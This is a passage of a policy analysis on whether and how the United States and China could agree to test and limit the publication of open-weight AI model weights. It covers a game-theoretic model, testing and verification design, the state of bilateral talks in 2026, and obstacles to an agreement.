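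Abiri finds similar reasoning among Chinese officials. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, though he also warned of unprecedented risks. China's 2023 rules on generative AI kept strict controls on content but dropped the draft's general licensing requirement. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri quotes, thinks this lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial, because Chinese officials make policy in private.

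The Chinese version of the argument is weaker on misuse. The strongest American models are closed, so a criminal who could not download a Chinese model would have to get past an American company's guardrails or use a weaker open model. Chinese restraint would therefore prevent more misuse than American restraint. But the Chinese version is stronger on market share, because Chinese companies have fewer chips and rely on free weights to attract users abroad.

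### When both arguments are self-fulfilling

A simple game shows how the two arguments can reinforce each other. Suppose each government decides whether to make its developers test their strongest models and hold back any that fail. The numbers are invented, and higher ones are better:

- The rule costs the country that adopts it 1 point in compliance.
- If only one country adopts it, that country loses 2 points of market share to the other.
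- Both countries gain 1 point of safety if one adopts the rule, and 6 points each if both do.

In each cell of the table, the first number is the American result and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China adopts the rule | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **United States adopts the rule** | 5, 5 | −2, 3 |
| **United States does not** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

The United States does best by matching China's choice, since it gets 5 rather than 3 by adopting the rule if China adopts it, and 0 rather than −2 by refusing if China refuses. China faces the same choice. Each government's best decision therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and both can end up with 0 when they could have had 5.

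With these numbers, the United States should adopt the rule if it thinks China is at least 50% likely to do so. If American officials believe that China will never restrain its developers, they will reject the rule, which gives Chinese officials evidence for saying the same about the United States. A Chinese refusal would in turn reinforce the American belief.

This happens only when the rule costs a country more than the safety it gains by acting alone but less than the extra safety it gains by joining the other country. Here the rule costs 3 points in compliance and lost market share, while acting alone adds 1 point of safety and joining the other country adds 5.

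If the market share at stake were 5 points instead of 2, the loss would be 6. Each country would then do better by refusing, no matter what the other did, so reassurance alone would not help. They would need an agreement that penalized refusal.

A country should adopt a safety rule without waiting for others if the safety it gains by acting alone outweighs the rule's burden. A rule requiring security for unreleased weights probably qualifies. Suppose the rule imposes a burden of 1 point, loses the country no market share, and prevents thefts that would have done it 4 points of harm. The country is then 3 points better off even if the other country does nothing.

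The table also leaves out that real governments can watch each other and change their minds. If the United States began with rules that were worthwhile whatever China did, it would risk little and would give Chinese officials some evidence that it was willing to restrain its own companies.

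## What the United States and China could agree on open release

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep talking about AI risks, but they have not agreed on any limit on publishing weights. But after the presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both countries wanted to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", and China's commerce ministry gave a similar reason for its draft export controls in October. Criminals can download any weights a developer publishes, so a government that wants to keep models from them has to decide which ones its developers may release.

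### What an agreement would have to specify

The two countries would first have to define which models an agreement would cover. A compute threshold would be the easiest definition to settle, because MOFCOM's draft and the laws of California and New York already use 10²⁶ operations. But that threshold would probably exclude most or all of the models that Chinese developers have published so far. The two countries could instead require developers to test models above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁵ operations, and use the results to decide which ones developers may publish.

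The tests would have to measure what a hostile user could get out of the weights, so testers would need to switch off the guardrails and fine-tune the model. They would all need to use the same budget, because a model that passes after $5,000 of hostile fine-tuning could fail after $500,000.

They would also need to run each test enough times. K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten tries. If its true success rate is 10%, another ten tries would produce no successes about 35% of the time, so one laboratory could pass K3 and another fail it without either making a mistake. With 100 tries, the chance of no successes falls below one in 30,000.

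Agreeing on who should judge whether a model passes is harder. The developer wants to release its model, its own government may want the same, and a rival government may want the opposite. An international body would be more neutral. Graylin and colleagues report that several people at the Shanghai conference in July supported, without prompting, a standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But an international body would take years to build. Until then, each government could judge its own developers' models and let the other's testers repeat some of the tests through an API. The developer would keep the weights private until the decision, and if the model passed, the rival could check everything once the weights were published.

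Finally, the agreement would have to cover breaches. A government can punish a company that publishes a model in defiance of it. If the government allowed the release, the other country can suspend its own commitments or tighten its chip controls. Neither response would recover the weights, so the country responsible should also have to hand over its test results at once, so that defenders know what the model can do.

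### Three forms of agreement

The possible agreements differ mainly in who could stop a release. Suppose Z.ai wants to publish a more capable successor to GLM-5.3.

| Form | What happens before release | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing methods | Z.ai tests the model by methods that experts in both countries accept, then decides for itself | Z.ai publishes despite a bad result |
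| Parallel national rules | Chinese law requires the test and lets officials refuse | Officials relax the rule or approve the model anyway |
| Binding limit | China has promised the United States to refuse if the model crosses a red line | The two governments disagree about whether it did |

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour the first form. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test whether models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, or make errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would trade concessions. They also propose that the two countries work together on safeguards that keep working after a model's weights are published, which neither has managed to build. But they warn the United States not to use the talks to press China to restrict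 open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry and Washington encourages open models at home.

This plan would require few resources and could start quickly, but it leaves out the hardest question, which is what to do about a model that fails testing. If the two countries agree on how to test models before release, they will eventually have to answer it.

Parallel rules would answer that question without a treaty. Each government would adopt its own rule for its own reasons, and the two might announce them together. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a precedent from 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government made its policy depend on the other's. For open release, China could replace its automatic export licence with a waiting period and a test, and the United States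 could extend its federal review to open-weight models and make it compulsory. Each rule would protect people in both countries from criminals. But either government could quietly weaken its rule later, especially if it thought the other was gaining customers.

A binding limit on open release would make agreement harder. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. But a ban on publishing models past a red line would burden China far more than the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic would be little affected because they already keep their strongest models closed, while Moonshot and DeepSeek would lose their main way of attracting foreign users. China would probably ask for something in return, such as better chips or limits on closed American models. MacCarthy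 and Schonander reject trading chips for restraint on open models, and few members of Congress would be likely to support such a trade.

Parallel rules look like the best of the three options for now. They can stop a release, which shared tests cannot, and they do not require either government to trust the other's promises. Shared tests would still be a useful first step, because national rules based on incompatible tests would be hard to compare. Abiri argued on 24 November that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would fit this approach.

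### Verification

Arms control treaties usually cover objects that their owners can count, move and destroy. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. If inspectors had found a hidden missile, its owner could have destroyed it too, largely undoing the breach. Some breaches of arms control, such as a banned nuclear test, are permanent, but the treaties work partly because so many breaches can be reversed.

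Violations of a ban on publishing certain weights would be easy to detect but very hard to reverse. Everyone can see a release on Hugging Face within hours, and anyone with enough chips can test the model, but by then thousands of people may have copies. The agreement would therefore have to rely almost entirely on measures taken before publication.

The important facts at that stage are hidden, so a developer can get an alarming test result and report a reassuring one. Lying is risky for the developer of an open-weight model, because outsiders can repeat the test once they have the weights. If the developer reports no successful attacks in ten tries and outsiders find a true success rate of 40%, the chance of getting the reported result by luck is about 0.6%. Outsiders cannot check a closed model's results this way without the company's help. The threat of exposure should deter a company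 that cares about its reputation, though exposure would not remove the copies already downloaded.

Secret training is harder to detect. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take 50,000 Nvidia H100s about two months. Satellite images can show a data centre of that size, but not whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' requests. Fine-tuning that adds a dangerous ability may need so few chips that nobody would notice it.

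A limit on publication alone has an advantage over limits on training: neither country needs to find every training run, because a model that stays private does not break the agreement. A government or company could still evade the limit by uploading weights under a false name or claiming they were stolen. Investigators could compare the released model's design and answers with those of known models, but a wholly new model would be harder to trace.

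A waiting period before a developer releases a model's weights would give evaluators time to test it. British and American evaluators tested K3 during such a period, but could not fine-tune it because they did not have the weights. An agreement could let them fine-tune models on the developer's own machines.

### What the government talks have produced

The two governments first met specifically to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The talks then lapsed, and there was apparently no formal round in 2025.

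Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 revived interest in talks. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI when they met in Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that, before the next round, the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. In September, officials discussed AI alongside trade in what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI.

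Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two countries announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as expecting the next exchange in November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

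The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the main result was an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They were further apart on civilian AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology. Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the AI dialogue by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

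The incident channel is the most concrete product of these talks, but much of it is still undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that no public statement covers who would staff it or what would follow an alert. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state broadcaster's commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, lists what the governments should settle: a common definition of major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what happens to a side that fails to report.

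The channel could help with open release before the two countries reach any agreement. If American testers found that a newly launched Chinese model gave dangerous help with pathogens, they could warn Beijing before the developer published the weights. Chinese officials would then have to act within days. But both governments say the channel is for incidents, and a planned release may not count as one until it has caused harm.

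### The Chinese safety association, WAICO and the scientists

China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. It includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several government-backed research bodies. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. The association's leaders credibly claimed official support, but its exact relationship with the state was unclear.

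As of June 2025, the association did not test models itself. Some of its members did, although Singer and colleagues write that the quality of their evaluations was sometimes unclear. American officials could therefore discuss methods with the association but could not rely on it to block a release. If China required models to be tested before publication, it would have to give one of the members or a new agency the authority to fail a model.

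The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, concentrates on training, data and computing power for developing countries. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, with access to models in place of loans. Because WAICO offers its members free models, it is an unlikely place to negotiate limits on them, but it could spread common tests. Graylin recommends that Western countries take part in its technical work instead of boycotting it.

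Scientists have gone further than governments, partly because their agreements bind no one. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed red lines for AI: no system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, copy or improve itself without human approval, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Yao is a leading figure in the Chinese safety association, so the ideas have a route to officials. But the red lines have no practical force until someone defines a test for each, and two laboratories could interpret "substantially" very differently.

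Other expert contacts are older. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have worked together on AI and security since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua's CISS. Such contacts let experts test definitions that officials can later adopt, without either government having to defend them in public.

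### Company safety frameworks as a substitute

Chinese developers could also publish safety frameworks like those of American companies, without waiting for an agreement. Each government could then require its developers to follow their published frameworks.

DeepSeek's December policy largely meets this standard, though it lacks fixed numerical limits and an outside judge. No other leading Chinese developer appears to have published anything comparable.

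Companies that publish weights could not simply copy an American framework that relies on monitoring and account bans. DeepSeek's practice of testing its models without guardrails is a better example to follow, and American developers of open-weight models could adopt it too.

A company can also easily rewrite its own framework before a profitable launch. China could make this harder by having developers submit their frameworks and test results when they register an export with MOFCOM. It could do this without an agreement with Washington.

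### Obstacles to an agreement

Each government suspects that the other wants to use safety to win the AI race. Chinese developers told Graylin that if the United States cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because companies short of chips are more likely to skimp on testing. Days before a conference in Wuzhen in early November, Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). It later restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips in the same week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times expects the United States to concede nothing on technology and to write global rules that keep other countries behind.

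American officials also have grievances, mainly about the alleged copying of American models. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. On that view, the United States should tighten chip controls whether or not China restrains its developers, which gives Beijing little reason to restrain them.

The United States and China could still reach some agreements despite their mistrust. Graylin cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules to avoid dangerous encounters while remaining enemies. He suggests that Washington could remove a few less sensitive Chinese companies from its trade blacklists as a trial, since it could put them back if talks failed. He also thinks that Chinese regulators would respond better to proposals about criminals using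 AI in cyber, biological and chemical attacks than to warnings about AI escaping human control. An agreement could start with those attacks, which both governments already say they are worried about.

Developing countries might object even if the two powers agreed to limit open release. Many cannot afford American services, and a local company can adapt a free Chinese model to its own language. Even Singapore, which is rich, built a model for its national AI programme on Qwen. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (The News International, 2026). That wording allows tests before release, but a broad ban would look to developing countries like two rich suppliers closing the market.

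A narrow limit on open release would take away much less, because developers could still publish versions without the dangerous abilities, at least outside programming. The two governments could offer poorer countries cheap hosted access to the withheld models, but those countries would then depend on a provider that could cut them off.

Developers in other countries could still release open-weight models. Neither government could order Mistral, a French company, to withhold one, for example. Someone in a third country could also take a model that had passed its tests and fine-tune it until it crossed a red line. But American and Chinese companies currently make nearly all the most capable models, so an agreement would cover most of the danger.

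That advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 in three years, and many more companies could build it. The United States could make safety tests a condition of selling chips abroad, and the EU could enforce its own rules on Mistral. Even so, a limit that only the United States and China accepted would delay the release of a dangerous ability by perhaps a few years, and other countries would have to join within that time for the limit to last.
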